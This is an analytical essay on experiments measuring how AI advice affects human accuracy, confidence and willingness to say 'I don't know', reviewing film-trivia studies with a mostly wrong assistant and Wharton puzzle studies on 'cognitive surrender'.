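The averages do set lower limits, however. In Study 3, people without the assistant declined to answer 31.7% of questions, while people with it declined 1.7% and answered 10.5% correctly. Even if all of those 12.2 points came from questions that people would have declined on their own, at least 19.5 points of declining must have become errors. By the same reasoning, at least 15.6 of the 27.8 points of correct answers in the unaided group became errors too. The assistant therefore turned many "I don't know" responses and many correct answers into errors.

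Requiring every participant to answer would have hidden most of the increase in errors. If the unaided participants in Study 3 had had to guess instead of declining, they might have got one in ten of those guesses right. Their error rate would then have been 69%, and the assistant would have appeared to add about 20 percentage points of errors instead of the actual 47.

Marcoccia and colleagues infer from the loss of correct answers that people "abandoned answers they knew, or could have reached". The experiments can't distinguish people who abandoned an answer they knew from people who consulted the assistant before searching their memory, because nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice. This also weakens their comparison with older research, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way toward an adviser's opinion. Those people had already given their own estimate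 and may have been readier to defend it.

### Confidence rose as accuracy fell

In Study 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without the assistant, their average confidence was 29.6 and they got 27.6% of the questions right. With it, their average confidence was 75.9 and they got 10.0% right.

The unaided participants look almost perfectly calibrated, but their average includes ratings for questions they declined, and it isn't obvious what it means to rate your confidence in "I don't know". If people rated those questions at zero, their confidence in the answers they gave averaged about 36, which is still close to the 33% of those answers that were right. With the assistant, so few people declined that this adjustment makes hardly any difference.

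A close match between averages does not show whether participants felt surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, and Marcoccia and colleagues do not report this, either with or without advice. People who were somewhat less sure of the assistant's inventions than of its rare correct replies could still have used their confidence to decide what to check. Judging by the averages alone, a confidence of 76 is high enough to explain why so few people declined, even if they were as cautious as ever about answering.

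Press coverage has made the findings look as if they came from a single experiment. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that declining to answer fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The figures for declining come from Study 1b, those for accuracy from Studies 2 to 4 combined, and those for confidence from Study 2. In Study 2, the only experiment that measured all three, declining fell from 17% to 1%. The unaided rate in the article was therefore about two and a half times the rate among the participants whose confidence it reported.

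OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026) reports the same combination. It is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The entry classifies the research as an incident in which AI harmed people's cognitive health, but six questions about films are weak evidence for that conclusion.

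### How much the scoring matters

The researchers picked questions that the assistant would get wrong, so people who followed it were bound to do badly. The fall in accuracy therefore mainly measures how often people followed the advice. It also depends on which answers the researchers accepted, and some of those choices favored people working alone.

Marcoccia and colleagues describe the stored replies as incorrect, but one of the 18 gives the turtle's color as green, which is on their list of acceptable answers. Another describes a uniform as white with dark blue trim, which is partly right, because "white" alone earns the point. Someone who copied every reply would score 5.6% on average (1 in 18) if the coders rejected the blue trim, and 11.1% (2 in 18) if they overlooked it. Participants in Study 4 scored 7.2%, about what one would expect from people who did little except copy.

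The question about Monica's vehicle is a bigger problem. She drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, but the researchers also accepted "a car". An unaided participant who has never heard of the film can therefore score a point by writing "a car", while one who copies "Fiat 500" from the AI scores nothing, despite also naming a car. The rule is defensible, since "a car" is true and "Fiat 500" is false, and being vague is another way of being careful about what one claims. But part of the gap in accuracy may reflect how specific people were rather than how much they knew.

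That part could be large, because one question in six is worth 16.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 17.3-point loss of accuracy in Study 3. If the researchers had accepted any car as correct, a person who copied every stored reply would have scored between 22% and 28%, close to the 27.5% that people working alone scored across Studies 2 to 4.

Common sense also helps with other questions. Most people asked to guess the color of a turtle would say green, and a cat is a fair guess for a pet in a story set in ancient Egypt. The unaided participants may have remembered little about these films and guessed well, while the assistant gave others more specific but wrong answers to write. Marcoccia and colleagues don't break accuracy down by question, but they have posted their data, so anyone could rescore the answers without the question about Monica's car and see how much of the gap remains.

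The figures for declining to answer don't depend on the list of correct answers. The rise in errors in Study 3 would remain even if every car named by people with the assistant counted as correct. Their error rate would fall by at most 16.7 points, to about 71%, which is still 30 points above the rate for people working alone.

### Whether the result would hold elsewhere

All six questions were about how things look in films. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason for the effect to be limited to that subject, because they think it comes from having a fluent answer available. They add that it held for both famous and obscure films, but they give no figures for individual questions. Their statistical tests show that the result would very probably recur with new participants, but not that it would recur with new questions, because the tests average each person's responses over the same six.

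Two of the films are Italian productions that few Americans are likely to have seen, and all the participants from Study 1b onward were based in the United States. Someone who has never seen *Like a Cat on a Highway* knows too little to check a confident reply about a Fiat. An accountant who asks a chatbot about tax, or a nurse who asks about a dose, usually knows enough to notice some mistakes. Such people might still say "I don't know" more often, or at least reject more of the bad advice, but the film questions can't show whether they would.

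The survey's researchers also provided the assistant, so participants could reasonably assume that the researchers wanted them to use it, or that nobody would offer a tool that was almost always wrong. Since participants had nothing at stake, copying its answer may have felt like doing the task as intended. The high confidence ratings in Study 2 suggest that many participants believed the advice, but they had nothing at stake in those ratings either. An experiment in which people used a chatbot they already knew, and whose mistakes they had experienced, would be a fairer test of everyday behavior.

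The researchers also didn't record whether participants consulted other sources. People working at home without the assistant could have used a search engine or their own chatbot. Probably few did, since this group got barely a quarter of the questions right and other chatbots did much better.

On July 9, 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to three commercial models. By the researchers' list of acceptable answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly got three right. Claude said the turtle was purple. It also said that the pirate ship's figurehead changes from one *Asterix* book to the next, which may be the best answer but isn't on the list. All three models showed pictures with at least one answer, so they were not working purely from memory. None correctly identified Monica's vehicle. GPT-5.5 said a scooter, Gemini said the bus,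 and Claude said a Toyota Auris, though a participant who wrote only "a Toyota" would have earned the point.

With advice of that quality, giving up "I don't know" could be worthwhile. Unaided participants in Study 3 got 40.5% of the questions wrong, whereas copying GPT-5.5's answers would have produced one error in six. Copying every answer from an assistant produces fewer errors than working unaided if the assistant is right more than about 60% of the time. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, copying gives a higher score once the assistant is right more than about 44% of the time.

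Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether usually correct advice would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. It probably would, because participants got no feedback and most couldn't tell that "finger waves" was wrong, so a correct reply would have looked much the same to them. Those who half remembered the film would have seen a correct reply match their hunch, which should make them even more willing to answer. People seem to give up less often with good help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants skipped fewer fraction problems and solved more while they had an AI to help.

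The harm would then come from the few questions that a good assistant gets wrong. A participant who relied on GPT-5.5 would have received five right answers and had no particular reason to doubt the sixth. She would probably have written that Monica rides a scooter instead of saying she didn't know.

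## Whether paying for accuracy brings "I don't know" back

In Studies 2 to 4, about half of the participants answered the film questions for money. They earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They declined 21% to 41% of the questions without an assistant but 2% to 8% with one, so the payments brought back only a few of the "I don't know" answers that the assistant had displaced.

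### What ten cents changed

In Study 2, Marcoccia and colleagues explained the payments only once, before the first question. They suspected that participants had forgotten about the money, so in Studies 3 and 4 they put a reminder beside every question. The table covers participants with money at stake. Each cell gives the figure without AI, then the figure with AI, and the last two columns can be calculated from the others.

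| Experiment | Declined (%) | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Accuracy among answers given (%) | Average result over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 21.1 / 1.8 | 33.4 / 17.3 | 45.5 / 80.9 | 42 / 18 | −7¢ / −38¢ |
| Study 3 | 40.7 / 7.8 | 26.9 / 16.0 | 32.4 / 76.2 | 45 / 17 | −3¢ / −36¢ |
| Study 4 | 39.3 / 7.1 | 27.1 / 14.3 | 33.6 / 78.6 | 45 / 15 | −4¢ / −39¢ |

Among people with the assistant, paying for accuracy raised the rate of "I don't know" responses from 1% to 2% in Study 2, a difference that could easily be chance. Payment combined with the reminders had a clear effect, raising the rate from 2% to 8% in Study 3 and from 1% to 7% in Study 4. Among people without the assistant, the rate rose by four to nine percentage points, but only the rise in Study 3 was statistically clear.

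Paying for accuracy reduced errors in both groups. In Study 3, the error rate of people working alone fell by 8 percentage points. They said "I don't know" correspondingly more often, and their share of right answers hardly changed. Among people with the assistant, the error rate fell by 12 points, with about half of that drop going to "I don't know" and half to right answers. Presumably people working alone were already using what they knew, while those with the assistant were not using all of what they knew.

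In Studies 3 and 4, paying for accuracy restored only about a third of the right answers lost because of the assistant, though Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". Some of the restored answers may have come from a search engine, which people had more reason to open once right answers earned money.

People also consulted the assistant less when they had money at stake. Requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 of the six questions in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. This drop alone could account for the extra declining in Study 3, where participants with money at stake did not consult the assistant on about a quarter of the questions. If they had declined 41% of those, as people without an assistant did, they would have declined 10% of all the questions, and they actually declined 8%. So almost everyone who read a reply may have answered, and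 "I don't know" may have come back only on questions where people hadn't consulted the assistant. Study 4 suggests this is not the full explanation, because the reply appeared beside every question and people still declined 7% of the time, though some of them may have ignored it.

Before collecting data, Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of paying for accuracy on how often people declined to answer. None of the three experiments supported this. On average, payment raised the rate of declining by about six points without the assistant and four with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers infer that AI and payment act largely independently.

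That inference is less certain than it sounds. In Study 3, the assistant reduced the effect of payment by an estimated 2.8 points, with a standard error of 4.2, so it could have halved the effect without the experiment detecting it. The result also depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, payment multiplied the rate of declining to answer by more than four among people with the assistant and by only 1.3 among the rest, which is the opposite of the prediction. The two measures will often give conflicting results when one group starts near zero.

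### What the answers cost

At these stakes, answering pays only when a person is more than 50% confident. In all six groups with money at stake, fewer than half of the answers people gave were right. People working alone came fairly close to breaking even, with 45% of their answers right in Study 3, but only 17% of the answers people gave with the assistant were right.

The average result over six questions is 60 cents times the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers. In Study 3, that comes to a loss of about 3 cents without the assistant (60 × (.269 − .324)) and 36 cents with it (60 × (.160 − .762)). Anyone who declined all six questions would have finished with zero, which is better than the average in either group.

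On the same terms, participants without money at stake would have lost about 8 cents working alone and 46 cents with the assistant. Having money at stake therefore improved the result by about 4 cents for people working alone and by about 10 cents for people with the assistant, who still lost far more than those working alone.

The threshold of one half applies only if participants believed they could really lose money. Six wrong answers cost 60 cents, but the base fee of 30 pence was worth only about 40 cents, and participants may have doubted that the researchers would collect the difference. If they assumed that the worst outcome was no bonus, anyone who expected to finish below zero had nothing to lose by guessing. That would help explain why money had such a modest effect in both groups.

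### Whether following the assistant was reasonable

Nobody told participants that the assistant was unreliable, and they never learned which of their answers were right, so they had to judge its reliability by what they already thought of AI.

If a participant believes the assistant is right with probability q, she can expect to earn 20q − 10 cents on average under the payoff rule by copying its answer, which is better than declining whenever q is above one half. If she has her own answer, she should give whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be right, as long as she thinks its probability of being right is above one half.

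In Study 2, participants with the assistant and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If they meant that as a probability, they expected to gain about 4.7 cents per answer, or 28 cents over the six questions. Instead, they lost 38 cents on average. They overestimated q, their chance of being correct, but answering was the right choice given that estimate.

The estimate was reasonable. Copying GPT-5.5's answers, five of which were right, would have earned 40 cents. A participant could have been right about chatbots in general and still wrong about the survey's assistant if she assumed it resembled the chatbot on her phone.

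She would probably have had to catch several mistakes to find out. Suppose she starts out believing that chatbots get 80% of such questions right, as firmly as if she had checked ten answers and found eight correct. If she knows one of the films well enough to catch a mistake, her estimate drops to 8 out of 11, or 73%. Catching six mistakes would lower it only to 8 out of 16, or 50%, the break-even point.

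She would learn faster if she suspected that the tool might be unreliable. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that it is right only one time in ten, and a 95% chance that it is right nine times in ten. After catching two mistakes, she should expect its next answer to be right with a probability of about 25%, and stop copying. But people working alone got fewer than two of the six questions right on average, partly by guessing, so few participants could have caught two mistakes.

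Marcoccia and colleagues write that the fall in declining to answer can't be "sensible delegation to a reliable tool". The assistant was unreliable, so their design does rule out that people answered more because the advice had made them better informed. But following the advice may still have been sensible given what participants knew. To test that, the researchers would have had to tell participants how often the assistant was right, or let them find out through feedback.

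People consulted the assistant less when they were paid for accuracy, which doesn't fit the idea that they simply believed it. If they thought it was right three times in four, they should have consulted it at least as often for money, since it was their best way to earn some. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible reason, which is that thinking takes effort. In its model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works one out herself. The rule resembles the one for when to search the internet, with the effort of thinking in place of the effort of searching. If avoiding that effort is worth two cents to her, and a right answer earns 20 cents more than a wrong one, she should accept advice that is up to ten percentage points less reliable than her own answer. Without money, being right matters less, so effort counts for much more. Stakes therefore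 give people a reason to search their own memory before they ask.

However, the model doesn't include an option to decline, and saying "I don't know" takes no more effort than copying. Effort can therefore explain why people copied an answer instead of remembering one, but not why they copied instead of declining.

### Three explanations and how to test them

Marcoccia and colleagues give three possible reasons why people stop declining to answer: they trust the AI, seeing an answer on the screen makes it feel easier to commit to one, or fluent prose prevents the doubt that would have made them pause. They did not design their experiments to tell these apart.

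If people say "I don't know" less because they trust the assistant, those who expect more of it should say it less often, and telling everyone that it gets nine in ten of these questions wrong should make the answer more common again. The high confidence in Study 2 fits this explanation. But thinking well of an adviser does not always change what people do with money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), the amounts people donated did not differ whether they had talked to an AI adviser, talked to a human adviser or had no advice. This is weak evidence against the trust explanation, because the AI tended to accommodate each person's own view, both kinds of adviser suggested about £36, and a question about a donation has no right answer that an adviser might know.

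Answering might instead feel less risky with the assistant, perhaps because people can partly blame it if the answer is wrong. They would then answer even when less sure, so they should give many answers in which they have little confidence. Study 2 collected a confidence rating after every question, so its data could show how many of their answers were rated below 50.

The averages are some evidence against this explanation. With money at stake, people working alone reported an average confidence of 37.7. Even if they rated every question they declined at zero, their confidence in the answers they gave would have averaged only 48. So by their own ratings, the people without the assistant were the ones who gave answers that weren't worth the risk. A cleaner test would show participants a suggestion that they know is random. If they still stopped declining, the mere presence of an answer would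 be enough to cause the change.

Marcoccia and colleagues lean toward fluency as the explanation. They connect it with what they call epistemia, a tendency to accept AI output unchecked because it sounds plausible. An experimenter could test this by keeping the answer and its stated reliability the same and varying only the prose, so that some participants read just "boar" and others read two sentences about Bloody Beard's figurehead. Making people wait before they answer should also help if the problem is that they stop thinking too soon.

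The nearest evidence is that longer explanations raise people's confidence in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations of roughly 60 to 120 words with versions of about nine words that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Given one right and one wrong answer, people would have rated the right one higher 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest versions, where chance is 50%. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had useful information that their text didn't convey.

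These models were from 2022 to 2024, and the participants rated answers and could not decline. A longer explanation also gives more apparent reasons, not just more polish, and being moved by reasons isn't irrational. Fluency may even work through trust, if people take good prose as a sign of knowledge, and then the two explanations would be hard to separate in any experiment.

### Why people did not discount the advice

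Research on advice from before chatbots would have suggested more resistance. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) described egocentric discounting, the habit of giving an adviser's opinion less weight than one's own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. People moved 37% of the way toward the advice when nothing suggested how good it was, 32% when the adviser seemed poor, and 48% when the adviser seemed good.

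In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants adjusted sensibly to better and worse advisers but still favored their own judgment when nothing justified it. This habit persisted even though they got feedback after every judgment and, in one experiment, the researchers told them how they compared with their adviser.

People in the film experiments probably followed the assistant so readily because many of them had no opinion of their own to favor. According to *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, people discount advice because they are confident in their first decision and have little trust in the advice. Both conditions were largely missing in the film experiments, since people working alone on the questions had an average confidence of 30 to 38 out of 100, and people with the assistant seem to have trusted it.

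The comparison is also awkward because a person can move a third of the way toward a number, but not a third of the way from answering "cat" to answering "monkey". *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* puts the typical weight of advice (how far people move toward it) at 0.3, and notes an earlier warning that such an average can hide a mixture of strategies. The average would also be 0.3 if three people in ten adopted the advice outright and the rest ignored it. On the film questions, far more than three in ten answers must have come from the assistant.

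Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that advice contradicting a person's hunch normally lowers her confidence, so wrong advice should have made people decline more. That reasoning applies only to people who had a hunch. An experimenter could check each group separately by having participants write an answer or "I don't know" before they saw the advice. People with an answer might well discount the advice as usual while those who had declined adopted it, in which case the assistant would do most of its harm to the most careful participants.

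### Larger penalties, bonuses and accountability

A ten-cent penalty is unlikely to deter someone who is 73.5% sure of her answer. Under the payoff rule, declining would become the better choice if a wrong answer cost her more than about 28 cents, or if she were paid about five cents for each "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues tested only one size of payment and leave open whether larger stakes, or a risk to people's reputation, would have a larger effect.

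Holstein and colleagues tried paying people extra to classify pictures themselves instead of accepting an AI's answer. Their 180 participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. For each picture, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the picture themselves. One group earned six pence for any right answer. A second group earned three pence for any right answer, plus three more if they had classified the picture themselves. A third group also earned three pence, with a six-pence bonus that applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

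The bonuses cut the share of pictures on which people accepted the AI's answer from 51% to 13% in the second group and 20% in the third. Accuracy barely changed, going from 64% to 63% and 65%. Much of the new independence was only apparent, because people in the second group often chose to do the work and then submitted the AI's answer anyway, at a rate of 45% compared with 17% without a bonus. Some had no doubt reached the same answer honestly, but others wrote that they did it for the bonus. The better-targeted bonus did help on pictures that people judged more accurately than the AI did, raising accuracy from 50% to 57%. None of these payments rewarded people for admitting that they didn't know, and the task gave them no way to say so.

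Holding people accountable for their decisions might work better than paying them small sums for accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues compare their result with research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for other information. They cite Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found in 2000 that people followed an aid's wrong recommendations less often when they were held accountable for accuracy.

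In a related experiment for NASA, reported in *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. She told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that their other instruments never were. Six times, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it an average of 3.92 of those six times, and only one never did.

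They underestimated the aid, thinking its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Since they knew the instruments were even more accurate, trust in the aid can't be the whole explanation. They were also steering with a joystick throughout and may not have looked at the instruments. The film participants had no such distraction, though many may have been in a hurry.

Accountability does not always help either. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

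A pilot who becomes more careful can find the right answer by reading a gauge, while a participant who became suspicious of the boar on the pirate ship could check it only against her memory of the film. If she remembered nothing about it, the careful response was to say she didn't know.

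## Reasoning puzzles with an assistant that is right or wrong at random

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School used puzzles and a chatbot that was right about half the time. Unlike the film questions, anyone can check these puzzles with simple arithmetic. Compared with working alone, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong. The pooled analysis of their three preregistered experiments covers 9,593 puzzle attempts by 1,372 participants.

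### A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. The best known asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The correct answer is five cents, although ten cents seems obvious. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. People can catch the mistake by adding the two prices, but they do this only if they suspect they are wrong.

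The original puzzles are now too familiar to work well. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, found that over half of 142 online volunteers had seen at least one of the puzzles before. Shaw and Nave therefore used seven puzzles adapted from a reworded set.

In Study 1, 359 people solved the puzzles in laboratory cubicles. 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer questions about the current puzzle with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, and a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject. On a call published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw said that people could have asked it about Winston Churchill or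 Pokémon cards.

### How often people followed wrong advice

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

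The 80% figure makes the harm look larger than it was. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles it was set to get wrong, so they copied a wrong answer on about 42% of them (.528 × .798). Yet their accuracy fell by only 14 points, so on balance about a third of the copied errors replaced a right answer. In the other cases the person would probably have been wrong anyway, often with the same answer, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes easily to mind. Schemmer and colleagues' objection to counting agreement as overreliance applies especially strongly here. By the same calculation, about half of the right answers people copied replaced an error.

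The follow rates also describe only people who chose to ask, and they may have asked mainly about puzzles they found hard. Shaw nonetheless recommends letting people choose whether to ask. In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), he said that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant.

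At the end of Study 1, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Part of this difference was justified, because people with a chatbot that was right half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles, five points more than people working alone. They were overconfident by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone. The effect was much milder than in the second film experiment, where confidence rose by 46 points while accuracy fell by 18. Still, people who had received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

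### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In Study 2, 485 participants had the chatbot on every puzzle except one randomly chosen puzzle, which served as the comparison. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. An assistant that was right half the time seems to have raised accuracy by about five or six percentage points with or without the limit, though these estimates are rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot.

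Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under the 30-second limit was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. When it was right, they did far better than people who had unlimited time but no advice. People under the limit followed correct advice less often than people without it (67% against 80%), possibly because some opened the chat and then ran out of time.

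### Payment together with feedback

In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. The rest got neither payment nor feedback.

Among people who consulted the chatbot, payment and feedback raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%, and the share of right advice they followed from 88% to 92%. People can evidently be selective about advice when they have a reason to be and can find out about errors. Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The film participants had money at stake but no feedback, and they still gave the assistant's wrong answers most of the time, which suggests that feedback may have accounted for much of the improvement. That comparison is loose, because people who doubt the assistant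 can solve a puzzle themselves but can't recall a film they never saw.

Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduced people's surrender to the AI. People did follow wrong advice less often, but the drop in accuracy from wrong advice was no smaller. Without payment and feedback, people solved 42.4% of the puzzles alone and 30.7% with wrong advice, a loss of 12 points. With payment and feedback, they solved 64.2% alone and 45.5% with wrong advice, a loss of 19 points. The difference between the two losses could be chance. But people who try harder get more answers right on their own, so they have more correct answers to lose when the assistant is wrong.

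### Who resisted

After the puzzles, participants rated their trust in AI and their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Trust was the most consistent predictor. In Study 1, more trusting people consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong advice. People with higher fluid intelligence followed less of its wrong advice. People who enjoy thinking also did better when the chatbot was wrong, apparently because they consulted it less, since they did not clearly reject more of its advice once they had asked. But in the pooled data, they rejected wrong advice more often.

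The trust result is harder to interpret because participants rated their trust after doing the puzzles. Someone who has just copied seven answers from a chatbot may rate it as trustworthy partly because she relied on it. Shaw and Nave could have ruled this out by asking about trust first, at the risk of making people think about trust while they worked.

### Cognitive surrender and "System 3"

Shaw and Nave call the pattern they found "cognitive surrender", which they define as "the behavioral and motivational tendency to defer judgment, effort, and responsibility" to an AI's output. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a particular task but keeps control of the reasoning. For example, a person is offloading if they turn the bat-and-ball puzzle into an equation and have a chatbot solve it, but surrendering if they paste in the puzzle and copy the reply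 without checking it. Shaw and Nave add that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a system that is usually better can be the best choice.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), other researchers use this distinction to explain why students learning mathematics retained less after using generative AI, even though calculators and spreadsheets had caused no such decline. The older tools left the reasoning to the student.

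Surrender is hard to measure because it is defined by how people think, while the experiments mainly record their answers. Shaw and Nave looked at trials where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted following the advice as surrender (73.2% of these trials) and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still answered incorrectly.

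The labels "surrender" and "offloading" can both misdescribe what a person did. Suppose someone works out the wrong answer, ten cents, on her own, and the chatbot confirms it when she asks. She is counted as surrendering even though she thought about the puzzle. Another person rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle alone, but she is counted as offloading even though she ended up delegating nothing. The 73.2% is better read as a rate of overreliance, since it doesn't measure how hard people thought. Their chat messages might show whether they asked for an answer or for a check.

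On the Capitol Forum call, Nave described the key finding as people's accuracy falling below its unaided level when the assistant was wrong. But any adviser with some influence will lower people's accuracy when it is wrong, even if it is usually right and worth following. The fall is better evidence of careless acceptance here than it would be with film questions, because quick arithmetic would have revealed the error.

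Shaw and Nave's larger theory, Tri-System Theory, is more contested. Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3, an external source of reasoning that can support or replace the other two. De Neys (2022) had already argued in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that critical assumptions behind the two-system picture are poorly conceived. Shaw and Nave concede that the picture is simplistic but defend it as useful.

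Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, reject System 3 in favor of their own "System 0", in which AI filters and arranges information before people think about it. They regard cognitive surrender as a new name for ordinary deference, such as accepting a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. They expect a confident human adviser giving the same answers to produce the same results. Shaw and Nave had no group with a human adviser, so their data can't test this prediction. But Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also cite research in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did, which gives some reason to doubt it.

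They also object that Tri-System Theory is built around people who decide to consult a chatbot, while people increasingly get AI output without asking for it, as in the summaries above search results. And they argue that if AI really is a system of the mind, people can't surrender to it, because people don't surrender to themselves.

Shaw and Nave don't seem to have published a reply, but they partly anticipate both points in their paper. Their theory includes a route they call "autopilot", in which a person adopts an AI's answer without thinking. They also place System 3 outside the brain and the self, which removes most of the contradiction but makes it less clear why AI should be called a third system of human thinking. The accuracy figures are the same whichever theory is right.

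### Benefit and harm on one scale

Because the assistant was right or wrong at random, the gain from right advice can be compared directly with the loss from wrong advice. The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved. The last column, which can be calculated from the others, shows how often the assistant must be right for people to solve as many puzzles with it as without it.

| Group | Alone | Right advice | Wrong advice | Break-even reliability |
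|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 36% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 31% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 53% |

In Study 1, wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 14.3 points compared with working alone, and accuracy was 39.5 points higher with right advice than with wrong advice. An assistant would therefore improve accuracy if it were right more than about 36% of the time (14.3/39.5). This break-even point is well below half partly because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so there were more errors to correct than right answers to spoil. When payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles, an assistant that was right half the time no longer helped.

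These figures are based on the assumption that people would consult and follow the assistant equally often regardless of its reliability. People who received feedback on a much better or worse assistant would presumably change how often they did so.

If Shaw and Nave had used only wrong advice, they would have found only the 14-point loss. The film experiments did use only wrong advice, so they show how many right answers people lose with a bad assistant but not how many the same people would gain with a good one. They also can't show whether people accept right advice more readily than wrong advice, which is the difference between using an assistant selectively and copying whatever it produces.

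Shaw and Nave's pooled estimate is that the odds of a correct answer were 16 times higher with right advice than with wrong advice. They describe this as correct responding being "over 16 times greater", which is easy to misread as 16 times as many correct answers. In Study 1, people solved a little over twice as many puzzles with right advice (71.0%) as with wrong advice (31.5%).

### What the puzzle experiments miss

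Marcoccia and colleagues point out that saying "I don't know" "was not a measured outcome" in these experiments. Participants typed their answers, so they could have written "not sure", but Shaw and Nave scored every response as right or wrong. Someone who doubted the chatbot's answer of ten cents and wrote "not sure" would have received the same score as someone who gave a different wrong number. Shaw and Nave also counted puzzles as wrong when people in Study 2 ran out of time, and these are the clearest non-answers in the data.

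If people working alone could decline even a few puzzles, the chatbot might no longer reduce errors. In Ackerman's earlier research, people declined about 7% of misleading mathematics and logic problems. Suppose the people working alone in Study 1 had declined 7% of the puzzles, all of which they would otherwise have got wrong, and that people with the chatbot never declined. The unaided error rate would then be 47.2% instead of 54.2%. With a chatbot that is right half the time, the error rate is about 48.8%, so the chatbot would add one or two points of errors instead of removing five, as it does when everyone must answer. To avoid adding errors, it would have to be right 54% of the time instead of 36%. The share of all puzzles answered correctly would still be five points higher with the chatbot.

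The assumption that people decline only questions they would have got wrong is generous. They would also probably decline less often on these puzzles than on the film questions, because the tempting answer feels right. People working alone in Study 1 were 65% confident on average but right 46% of the time. Requiring an answer therefore hides less here than it would have in the film experiments, where people without the assistant declined up to 44% of the questions.

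Requiring an answer to every question also has the advantage that the groups' accuracy is measured on the same questions and each confidence rating refers to an actual answer. When people can decline, those working alone will tend to answer the questions they find easier, so their accuracy is measured on a different set of questions from that of people with an assistant.

Study 3 collected confidence ratings after every puzzle, which give some idea of what people would have done with a "skip" button. Average confidence was 82% with the chatbot and 78% without it. It was no lower when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, although people solved 38% of the puzzles when it was wrong and 74% when it was right. If people had skipped puzzles whenever their confidence fell below some threshold, they would therefore have answered about as often after wrong advice as after right advice.

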